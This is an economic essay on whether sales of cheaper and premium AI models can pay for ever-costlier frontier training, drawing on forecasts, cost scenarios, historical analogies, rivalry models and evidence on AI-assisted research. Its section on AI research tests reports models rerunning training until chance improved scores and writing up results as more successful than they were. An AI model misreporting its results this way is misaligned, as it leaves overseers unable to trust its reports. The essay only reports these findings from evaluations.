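Moravec expected machines comparable to a lizard by 2010 and to a human by 2040. Humphrys, writing at about the same time, thought progress would stop short of the human level. Moravec expected it to continue for commercial reasons. Each machine would lack the precision, strength or intelligence for some job that customers wanted done, and competition to fix the shortfall would attract more investment.

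He acknowledged that the record of earlier robots gave reason for caution. In the 1980s small companies built robots that could carry goods, clean floors and patrol buildings. Many customers were interested until they found that changing a route required an expensive expert. Buyers also wanted six months without trouble, and they rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. These machines worked but did not earn enough to pay for their successors.

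Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, told the same story but postponed the lizard to 2020. By 2003, Sony had sold hundreds of thousands of robot dogs, and a $200 robot vacuum cleaner was selling too. In an encyclopedia article, Moravec (2003) expected human-level robots within fifty years only if progress keeps its pace and "spawns a large industry".

Robot vacuum cleaners became a mass product, but they did not lead to a robot that could do almost any simple chore by 2010 or 2020, so one successful product doesn't guarantee a more capable successor. Chatbots that could write software arrived without earlier machines that matched the intelligence of a lizard or a mouse. Commercial success may still lead to better language models, since sales help finance their successors, though investors have also supplied much of the money.

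Moravec's robots also had a financial advantage over frontier models, because the computing power they needed was due to arrive through the ordinary computer market. Computing power for a given price had been doubling every year, so a robotics company could wait for cheaper computers that other customers had paid to develop. He thought using supercomputers earlier would have been pointless, since a robot's computer could at best replace a driver earning perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. A frontier developer can't wait without losing its lead, so it has to buy enormous amounts of computing at today's prices. Each generation of models must therefore earn much more than the last if sales alone are to fund further generations.

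### Russell's estimate of the prize

The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated the value of human-level AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He supposed that it would give everyone on Earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent annual gain of that size is worth $674 trillion ÷ 0.05, or about $13.5 quadrillion, today.

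Russell (2022) repeated the estimate in *If We Succeed* and lowered it to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology took ten years to spread, or $6.8 quadrillion if it took twenty. He argued that a general system would be worth far more than a collection of narrow ones because it could take on a whole project, such as building a bridge, without large numbers of specialists and subcontractors.

In the book he called the $13.5 quadrillion figure a crude ballpark. It is useful for showing that AI budgets are tiny compared with the possible benefit, but it needs several adjustments before an investor could use it. If human-level AI is 30 years away, the benefit is worth about $3.1 quadrillion in today's terms. If an investor thinks a developer has a 1 percent chance of building it and would keep 1 percent of the benefit, the expected return is about $310 billion, which would still support a very large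 research programme.

If the investor wants a return of 15 percent a year instead of 5, as someone backing a risky company might, the prize is worth less than $7 billion today, with the same chance of success and the same share of the benefit. The 1 percent figures are only illustrations, but the higher discount rate alone reduces the value by a factor of more than 40. A social benefit large enough to justify public spending can still look distant and modest to a private investor.

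Russell's figure is also the total value of the change, not the marginal return on the last step. He notes that world output per person rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010 without human-level AI. If cheaper systems could deliver half of the next tenfold rise, only the other half would support building more capable ones. His argument about generality is a reason to think they couldn't, but his estimate doesn't test that argument.

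### How much investment GATE finds optimal

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and how automation funds further investment across the world economy. In the simulation, investment buys effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, so the same hardware counts for more as algorithms improve. Effective compute lets AI do a growing share of tasks. This automation raises output, and the economy puts part of the extra output back into AI.

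Tasks are complements in GATE, as they are in the work on weak links. The default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. If nobody changed jobs, unlimited output from half the tasks would multiply total labour output by about 3, and unlimited output from 95 percent of them would multiply it by about 100. These multiples would be smaller at an elasticity of 0.5, and much smaller at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

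Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the simulation's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Epoch had put actual spending on computing by the main AI companies at around $200 billion a year. The optimum is so large mainly because the world's wage bill is roughly $50 trillion a year, and AI would take over much of it after full automation. If full automation were 20 years away, a year's wages would be worth about $19 trillion today at a 5 percent discount rate. If AI then produced as much as the workers it replaced, at negligible cost, spending $25 trillion now could be worthwhile if it brought full automation forward by about 16 months.

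Several assumptions make the optimum so high. According to Epoch AI, investors in the default version are certain that every task can eventually be automated. Full automation needs a training run of about 3 × 10³⁶ calculations, adjusted for better algorithms, which is some 60 billion times the largest run at the start of 2025. The plausible range is 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The default version also assumes that workers move freely to whatever tasks remain.

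The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), assumes that a benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise a typical household's consumption over time. This is the most important assumption for private funding, because the planner counts every benefit, whoever receives it, and does not have to earn revenue by selling AI services. Epoch chose this approach to avoid guessing how AI markets would be organised, but whether a cheap rival takes a frontier developer's customers depends on how those markets are organised.

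Epoch added optional settings to make the results more realistic. One accounts for research benefits that the company paying for the research cannot capture, and turning it on barely changed optimal investment in 2025. That setting covers only research on chips and software, and leaves out the earnings a developer loses on a finished model when competitors undercut it. Another setting has investors assume a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. With both on, optimal investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far above real spending.

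Potlogea and Ho were unsure why the gap was so large. They suggested that investors might fear future regulation or taxes, or that physical tasks might be expensive to automate, and accepted that the simulation could be wrong in ways investors could see. They still thought the results were some evidence that the world was investing too little. Epoch AI was more cautious when it launched GATE, calling an initial investment of nearly $20 trillion a year unrealistic and advising against reading the results as precise predictions.

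GATE makes a good case that AI able to do all human work would justify far more spending than the world has seen, provided such AI is possible and computation is the way to get it. But its $25 trillion investment total includes chip factories and the computers that run finished models, as well as training. Some of that money would be well spent even if nobody trained another frontier model, since cheaper systems also need computers. The total is therefore not an estimate of how much investors should pay for greater capability.

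### The short step from animal to human

If the step from animal-level to human-level AI is small, investors who have paid for the first need to keep funding the work only a little longer to reach the second, so weak sales in between might not matter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, supplied the main premise while warning that progress could be surprisingly sudden. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains his reasoning that, in brain structure or the evolutionary work involved, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people tend to imagine the two as about equal. AI that took ten years to go from mouse to chimpanzee might then pass through the whole human range almost overnight.

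Moravec's *Robots, After All* suggests something similar, using evolutionary time as a rough measure of engineering difficulty. Robots had covered in about 20 years what took evolution 200 million, so the remaining 350 million might take another 35 years. At that rate, the six or seven million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would take about eight months of engineering.

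A step that takes little time can still be expensive. In Moravec's table, the human-level robot needs 20 times the computing power of the monkey-like one. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every year, a developer could wait a little over four years and pay the same amount for the human-level system as for the monkey-level one. A developer that didn't wait would pay 20 times as much, so if training the monkey-level system had cost $4 billion, training the human-level one would cost $80 billion. Investors might well refuse to fund that, even if the human-level system were only eight months away.

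The history of game-playing programs is also evidence against AI passing quickly through the range of human ability. Katja Grace, who studies AI progress, found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Programs for the board game Go also improved gradually, before a large jump in 2016. Slate Star Codex considers several explanations, including that the human range really is wide. On one measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and people is proportionally smaller than the gap between mice and chimpanzees but larger in absolute terms, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

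If the range of human ability were wide, AI developers would need funding for longer to cross it, but they would also have more to sell along the way. A system that matched a weak accountant would have customers, and one that matched a good accountant would have more. If the range were narrow, there would be few products in between, and investors would have to pay for the whole improvement in advance.

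Language models make the comparison with animals less useful, because they learned to converse and write programs without first learning to find their way around a house. They are already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Their funding depends on the cost of fixing the specific weaknesses that customers would pay to have fixed, and we can't estimate that cost from brain sizes or evolutionary dates.

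## The case that the best systems become a premium product

In the middle view, the AI market would resemble the car market. Most drivers buy an ordinary car because it gets them to work, and a minority pays several times as much for something better. Similarly, cheap models would do most of the work, and what a few demanding customers spent would determine how much developers could invest in the next frontier model.

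Estimates of the premium market's size vary widely. An investor writing in Every's *After automation* calls the market for AGI "surprisingly small" and expects most of the money to go to models that are good enough at general reasoning and excellent at one specialised task. The essay gives no figures, and investors have a stake in such forecasts.

### A luxury tier in 2030

The most detailed numbers come from *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, which Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN wrote in July 2026. Its costs are scenarios based on growth rates he assumes, and its probabilities for different futures are his own judgements. He discloses that he developed the calculations with Anthropic's Claude and had OpenAI's ChatGPT comment on drafts. The analysis covers both companies.

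He starts from a frontier training run that costs $1.5 billion in 2026 and assumes that developers use 2.5 times as much computation each year. Computation also gets cheaper, but slowly, because memory is in short supply and now makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components. If memory prices return to normal from 2028, the price of computation falls by 25 percent a year, and the cost of a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75, or about 1.9, each year. If the shortage lasts until 2030, the price of computation falls by only 10 percent a year, and the cost of a run grows by a factor of 2.25 each year.

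| | Cost in 2026 | Multiplied each year by | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier run, memory prices ease | $1.5 billion | 1.875 | $18 billion |
| Frontier run, shortage continues | $1.5 billion | 2.25 | $38 billion |
| Matching the previous frontier | $40 million | 0.6 | $5 million |

In 2026, a frontier run costs about 40 times as much as matching the previous frontier. In 2030, it costs between 3,600 and 7,400 times as much. These ratios depend heavily on the assumed growth in computation. If developers only doubled computation each year, a frontier run in 2030 would cost $7.6 billion in the cheaper scenario instead of $18 billion. The $5 million cost of matching the previous frontier in 2030 covers only extra training on an open-weight model that somebody else has already paid to develop.

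Matsuoka expects premium customers to come from long jobs that software carries out with little supervision, new science and engineering, and regulated work where mistakes are serious. Routine programming, drafting and searching through documents would go to cheap models. He thinks premium work might plausibly account for 10 to 20 percent of tokens.

Whether that is enough depends on prices. Contracts, regulatory approval and the trouble of switching might keep premium prices steady while cheap models get cheaper. Or customers might move so much work to cheap models that premium prices fall too. In Matsuoka's version of the second case, a premium token always costs seven times as much as a cheap one. If the cheap price halves, the premium price does too, and a frontier developer must sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

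If premium prices follow cheap ones down and the memory shortage lasts, data-centre hardware bought in 2028 or 2029 would need premium prices on 21 to 38 percent of its tokens to break even, more than the plausible share. If premium prices held, 10 to 17 percent would be enough. They were holding in May 2026, when Anthropic took about 42 percent of OpenRouter's revenue with 11 percent of its tokens, nearly six times as much per token as everyone else.

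Matsuoka does not consider a stable premium tier likely. He gives a 20 percent chance to a future in which usage grows at least 2.5-fold a year and frontier developers keep a lasting premium. He gives an 18 percent chance to one in which premium prices hold, but much of the profit comes from software that sends each task to a suitable model, reserving frontier models for hard ones. He gives a 25 percent chance to a crash, in which demand grows too slowly or premium prices collapse, and a major developer has to raise rescue money or merge.

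### How much premium customers would have to spend

A developer's gross margin is the share of its sales left after the cost of running its models. At a gross margin of 50 percent, a developer that replaces an $18 billion training run every year needs $36 billion a year in premium sales to pay for it, before any other research costs. A $38 billion training run requires $76 billion a year.

Those totals depend heavily on how long the model stays useful. If rivals force a replacement after six months, the developer needs sales at a rate of $72 billion a year to support the $18 billion run. If the model lasts two years, $18 billion a year is enough. Failed experiments and other research raise the required sales. If the final run were only a third of the development budget and the model lasted one year, the developer would need $108 billion of sales that year.

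The main obstacle is finding enough work for which customers will pay $10 per million tokens when a cheap model costs a few cents. Total volume is less of a problem. At $10 per million, $36 billion pays for 3,600 trillion tokens a year, and Google alone was processing 3,200 trillion a month by May 2026. But much of Google's total, as Matsuoka points out, comes from features nobody has chosen to buy, such as the AI summaries it adds to search results.

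Premium sales would also have to grow twelvefold in four years to keep paying for frontier runs, because the cost of a run rises that much in the cheaper scenario. If sales grew by only 50 percent a year and the developer spent a constant share of them on training, its budget would buy twice as much computation each year as the year before (1.5 ÷ 0.75, since the price of computation falls by 25 percent a year), rather than 2.5 times as much. If sales stopped growing, the budget would still buy a third more computation each year. A limited premium market would therefore slow the growth of training runs well before it stopped it.

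A premium market would also limit the number of developers. If it were worth $100 billion a year, it could support two companies that each needed $36 billion in sales, or one that needed $76 billion. The remaining companies might find their models easier to fund, since less competition usually means higher margins. At a gross margin of 75 percent, a company could pay for an $18 billion training run with only $24 billion in sales.

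### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that the premium will not last. He thinks open-weight models have made AI models interchangeable, and that profits will go to companies with private data, working systems and their customers' trust. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, which he says matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected that a frontier training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

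DeepSeek's own papers support the figure if the costs of two training stages are added together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3, the earlier model from which R1 was developed, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports another 147,000 hours, or $294,000, for turning V3's base into R1, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

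This is the price of chip time for the training that worked. The total in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions preparatory experiments on a smaller model but gives no cost for them. Neither total includes salaries. DeepSeek's full training cost was therefore higher, but the papers do not give enough information to say by how much.

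The reported chip time is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas for the computation a model needs and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better than V3. DeepSeek's methods saved more than nine tenths of the chip time needed for a similar model. Grogan's comparison, in which R1 costs roughly a thousandth of the projected amount, is less useful because it compares the cost of a finished model with a forecast of what the leading companies would spend on later ones.

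R1 also did not quite match o1. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored about the same as o1 on a mathematics competition for American school students (79.8 percent against 79.2), but lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7) and short factual questions (30.1 against 47.0). Because OpenAI had got there first, R1 is good evidence that a follower can catch up cheaply, but little evidence of what it costs to lead.

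Once a strong base model exists, a follower's extra training can cost very little. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a similar case, the Chinese model MiniMax-M1, whose three weeks of extra training cost $530,000. Both examples fit the falling cost of imitation in Matsuoka's scenarios, and suggest that his starting figure of $40 million may be too high if it is meant to cover only computing.

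Grogan has better evidence against the assumption that frontier training runs must keep growing. OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, than for GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 was still the more capable model because of the training that followed. That later training also costs money, so OpenAI's total budget may not have fallen. But if frontier models did become cheaper to develop, a smaller premium market could pay for them. Rivals could use the same savings to catch up, so the developer would gain only if it saved more on development than it lost in sales from having a shorter lead.

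### Airliners that stopped getting faster

Commercial aviation shows how a premium product can fail to pay for its successor. Passenger aircraft got faster for decades, and in the 1960s Britain and France, the Soviet Union and the United States all set out to build supersonic airliners. British planners had estimated a market for 150 to 500 aircraft, but only 14 Concordes entered commercial service, all with the British and French state airlines. A Concorde cost twice as much as a Boeing 747 and carried about a quarter as many passengers, so each seat cost about eight times as much. The sonic boom also ruled out supersonic flight over most land.

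The programmer Maciej Cegłowski argues in *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014) that airliners stopped getting faster because ordinary jets were good enough. Few passengers cared much whether an ocean crossing took six hours or three. Each doubling of speed also saves less time than the one before. The first takes three hours off a six-hour flight, and the second takes off only an hour and a half.

British Airways eventually made an operating profit on Concorde by raising fares and keeping little more than the London to New York route. That profit excluded the cost of developing the aircraft, and even of buying them. It was nowhere near enough to fund a new aircraft, though it kept the existing ones in service.

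Investment in aviation continued in other directions. Boeing used its own money to develop the 747, but resisted a request to pay even a quarter of the cost of the American supersonic project, which Congress cancelled in 1971. When NASA tried again in the 1990s, Boeing concluded that a supersonic airliner could succeed only if it matched the best ordinary jets on noise and running costs, which it could not do. NASA then lost its industrial partner and ended the programme, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why We Don’t Have an SST*.

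AI resembles this case wherever there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Once a model transcribes clear recordings almost perfectly, a better one adds little, and customers will want lower prices or faster results instead. Frontier models also cost more to run, as Concorde did.

The comparison with supersonic travel is weaker for work that cheap models cannot do. A more capable model may let a company do something new, whereas a faster aircraft takes passengers to the same city sooner. Supersonic travel also never became cheap, while followers like DeepSeek quickly bring last year's frontier abilities to the mass market. Premium AI customers therefore help pay for improvements that everyone else receives later.

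Cegłowski expected computing to follow aviation. People were happily moving from desktop computers to less powerful phones, and he thought chipmakers were turning away from extreme performance because most people didn't need it. He was right about browsing and taking photographs, but AI then created enormous demand for the most powerful chips. Demand for performance can therefore grow again when a new use appears, even if existing uses need little more of it.

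### Chip factories that kept getting dearer

The factories that make those chips are a more encouraging precedent for frontier developers. Each new generation of chips packs in more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and costs more to manufacture. Cegłowski noted that Intel had to build a new factory and production line every two years. As costs rose, most manufacturers stopped trying to make the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries, a large American manufacturer, stopped work on its next generation of chips in 2018, leaving Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and Intel as the main companies still competing to make them.

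The companies that dropped out did not necessarily close. Many of the chips that control car windows, washing machines and power supplies work well when made with older methods, so their makers have no reason to pay for newer ones. Phones and data centres benefit from better chips, and their buyers have kept paying for more advanced factories. Good-enough products took a large part of the market, but investment in the best ones continued.

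Frontier AI has several of the same features. Development costs are rising, only a few companies can afford them, and older models remain useful for most purposes. One frontier model can also serve customers in many industries, as one TSMC factory makes chips for many designers, so no single group of buyers has to cover the whole cost.

However, a chipmaker is much better protected from imitators than a frontier developer. A competitor needs specialised machines, years of manufacturing experience and billions of dollars to match an advanced factory, while R1 came close to o1 with a few million dollars' worth of chip time. A chipmaker can also spread the cost of a factory over many years of sales, because the factory can make older kinds of chip long after it has ceased to be advanced. A frontier model loses much of its market share within months, and a developer that replaces its model annually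 would have about one year to recover $18 billion.

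## The case that funding does not wait for sales

Developers may spend more on frontier models than current sales justify. A new model can keep customers from leaving for a rival, or help researchers build the next one. Governments may pay for military reasons, and some investors believe that human-level AI is close enough to be worth years of losses. If these motives are strong, frontier funding would not end just because cheaper models already met customers' needs.

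### Why rivals train when neither gains

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a company with a secure market gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces profits the company was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose one developer has the market to itself and earns $10 billion. A better model would raise its earnings to $13 billion but cost $4 billion to train. The extra $3 billion would not cover the training cost, so the developer keeps selling the old model.

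Competition reverses the established developer's choice. If a newcomer's better model would cut the developer's earnings to $3 billion, training such a model first is worth $10 billion, because the developer then earns $13 billion instead of $3 billion.

Two established developers can push each other into spending on new models even when those models bring in no extra money overall. Suppose each earns $10 billion if neither trains a new model, and training costs $4 billion. A developer that trains alone earns $16 billion before that cost, while the other earns $3 billion. If both train, each earns $10 billion before the cost. The table gives the first developer's profit after paying for any training.

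| First developer's choice | If the second keeps its old model | If the second trains a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| Train a new one | $12 billion | $6 billion |

The first developer earns more by training a new model, whether or not the second trains one. Training adds $2 billion to its profit if the second holds back and $3 billion if the second trains too. The second faces the same choice, so both train, and their joint profit falls from $20 billion to $12 billion. A single company that owned both would not train a new model, because no combination of new and old models brings in more than the $20 billion it already earns.

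Investors in this example require a marginal return, as the sufficiency argument assumes, but they measure it against what the old model would earn after a rival had overtaken it. The drop from $10 billion to $3 billion is only an assumption, though newer rivals do take business from frontier models quickly on OpenRouter.

If its rival trains a new model, a developer's own new model is worth $7 billion to it, so rivalry justifies training only up to that cost. In the cheaper of Matsuoka's scenarios, the cost of a frontier training run nearly doubles each year, which would raise it from $4 billion to $7.5 billion in one year. Both developers would then keep their old models unless earnings also grew.

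Both developers would also prefer an agreement to hold back, which would raise each one's profit from $6 billion to $10 billion. If they expected to compete for many years, they might keep to it. Breaking it would gain a developer $2 billion in the first year but cost it $4 billion in every later year, once the other had started training too. However, competition law restricts such agreements, each developer would need to know what the other was training, and a newcomer would have no reason to join.

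Anthropic's public position fits this pattern, though its stated concern is safety, not profit. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was urging an industrywide pause in AI development. In October, Anthropic filed a registration statement, which an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of that document, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

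### When a small lead wins most of the market

The reward for training is larger in a winner-takes-most market, where a small lead in quality wins a large share of sales. Suppose two models cost the same, and each point of extra quality multiplies the odds that a customer chooses the better one by 1.5. A one-point lead then wins 60 percent of the market, and a five-point lead wins 88 percent. If each point multiplied the odds by only 1.1, a five-point lead would win 62 percent.

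Small differences in quality can matter a lot to customers with long jobs, because mistakes build up. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot correct itself finishes a 100-step job without a mistake in 37 percent of attempts. At 98 percent accuracy per step, that falls to 13 percent. A customer may therefore pay far more for a model that looks only slightly better on a test of single steps.

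A large prize can attract a lot of money from investors who know most of them will lose. If the winner will earn $20 billion and two developers have equal chances, each can justify spending up to $10 billion, so together they could spend the whole prize.

The AI market seems to reward the leader without giving it all the business, and so far companies have survived falling slightly behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, yet Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in three months. Customers can use several suppliers, and a leader that runs short of chips has to leave some business to others.

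If one developer won outright, it would become the secure seller in Arrow's example and have less reason to replace its own model. A winner-takes-most market could therefore produce very high spending during the contest and slower growth afterwards.

### Using a model to build its successor

A developer can also use a frontier model to do AI research. The model may then be worth training even if customers would pay little extra for it, because it makes the next one cheaper or brings it forward. The test of whether to train becomes:

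new model's margin + value of its help with later models − margin the old model would have earned ≥ training cost

In the earlier example, a new model earned $5 billion from customers but left its developer $2 billion worse off than keeping the old one would have. Suppose the developer also planned to spend $8 billion building the new model's successor, and using the new model in that work cut the cost by a quarter. The $2 billion saved would close the gap.

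Research automation can make the next model cheaper to develop, let developers wait longer for sales, and perhaps help them reach much more valuable products. But it is worth nothing to investors unless some later model earns enough, from customers or from a government.

Anthropic has made this idea central to its case to investors. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in its registration statement is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress (quoted in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible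 cause.

A registration statement has to warn investors about what could go wrong, so a warning about losing to rivals is partly routine. Still, investors knew about the plan when they bought shares in the offering, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a "blockbuster." Some may have cared only about Anthropic's growing sales.

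### How much faster research has become

Citing Anthropic's own figures, Fortune reports that Claude models write more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and that the company's engineers deliver about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better models, though, and some of it may be work that engineers would not otherwise have bothered to do.

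METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on the models themselves. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

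The public evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Using benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic, but only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on whether AI caused the acceleration.

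Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. More training computation also improves models, so for overall progress to double without extra computation, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments are equally important, and the computing does not grow faster than before, making improvements *k* times as fast takes *k*² times as much labour, or four to nine times as much in this case. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

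For an investor, this means a model can help researchers enormously but speed up progress much less. Under the same assumption, doubling the rate of improvement again would take another fourfold increase in labour, or more computers for experiments. Automating research therefore saves wages but may increase the demand for chips.

Faster research also does not always mean higher profits. If only one developer speeds up, its lead grows and it has longer to sell each model before a rival catches up. If all of them double their pace, a follower that was six months behind catches up in three. Each developer then has half as long to recover its training cost, which lowers its profit unless the better models bring in more money or cost less to develop. As in the example of the two rivals, every developer may have to automate its research even if doing so leaves all of them with less profit.

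### What models cannot yet do in research

Controlled tests suggest that AI still depends on people for important parts of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

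OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look more successful than they were. A company using them would have to pay experts to check the work, which would reduce the saving.

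Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method, but still fell short of the original result. This suggests that the models have trouble both coming up with a research idea and carrying it out. The experiment used only one invention, so the percentages may not apply to other research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI on a broader task. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out a long series of actions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude Opus 4.8, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

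The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors who graded the two papers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but they also had months of experience with the exact questions.

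More recent tests have found similar weaknesses. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America reports that models continued to improve quickly at tasks a computer can check, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes another test that month, which gave five models 25 machine-learning research challenges and 12 hours to work on them. All five fell below the target. In autonomous experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect, newer models differed greatly in how well they chose and ran experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

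These failures are compatible with METR's finding that research has sped up, because AI can save a developer time without fully automating research. If engineering takes 80 percent of a team's time and AI reduces that to almost nothing, the team works about five times as fast, even though people still choose the questions and judge the results. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said this saved researchers several weeks, but that the company did not mention it in the model's 81-page technical description.

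The evidence supports counting faster research as part of the return on a frontier model today, but it gives much less support to predicting that the next model will pay for itself by designing its successor.

### Military and state money

If two countries each fear that the other will gain a military advantage from AI, they are in a similar position to the two developers, except that they could lose security as well as money. Either might fund a frontier model that no private investor would.

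The government funding known so far is small compared with the cost of leading the field. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about half of what Matsuoka estimates a single frontier training run would cost in 2026. The contracts were mainly for developing military uses of AI, so they made the government more a customer than a replacement for investors.

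China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8.2 billion, in January 2025. That would pay for five frontier runs at Matsuoka's 2026 price but less than half of one at his lower estimate for 2030. The fund also supports the wider AI industry, so only part of its money could go to frontier models.

The United States could afford much more, since an $18 billion training run would take about 2 percent of its roughly $1 trillion annual defence budget. But a government might decide it only needs to stay close behind its rival. DeepSeek's experience suggests that this costs far less than leading. The government might also prefer drones and other narrow systems that an army could use sooner. In either case, public money would keep AI research going but would not replace everything that private investors had spent on the frontier.

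The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, cites an earlier example, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance AI and computing. The Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on it in the 1980s, which is around $3 billion in today's prices, or the cost of two of Matsuoka's 2026 training runs. The administration hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would dominate the technology. The programme failed to meet its own goals. Its history is good evidence that international rivalry can lead governments to fund ambitious AI research before there is a market, but also that such funding can be temporary.

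Governments can also help without paying for training. The AI Now Institute calls the US government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, citing its use of executive powers and reluctance to regulate as well as its investment. This help makes private funding easier to raise, but it would be of little use if investors no longer wanted to fund frontier models.

### Belief in AGI

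People who expect human-level AI soon may see current sales as almost irrelevant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. An investor who agreed would care more about which company built such a model first than about its profits in 2027. Clark's company benefits if investors share his view, though the view may still be sincere.

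The AI Now Institute argues that talk of AGI keeps investment going to a few companies that already control the necessary computers and data. Because AGI is always described as close, developers can ask for more money without first fixing the faults of existing models. Warnings that AI might threaten humanity can have the same effect, since they make the technology seem powerful and encourage governments to race to develop it. The institute cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

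One reply is that the promises have since become easier to test. Models now do a substantial part of AI research, and METR's estimate of twice the earlier pace surprised some people outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Anthropic's redactions are also a reason to doubt that its claims are only promotion, because a company that wanted only attention would have published its most impressive evidence. But the redactions also prevent critics from checking that evidence.

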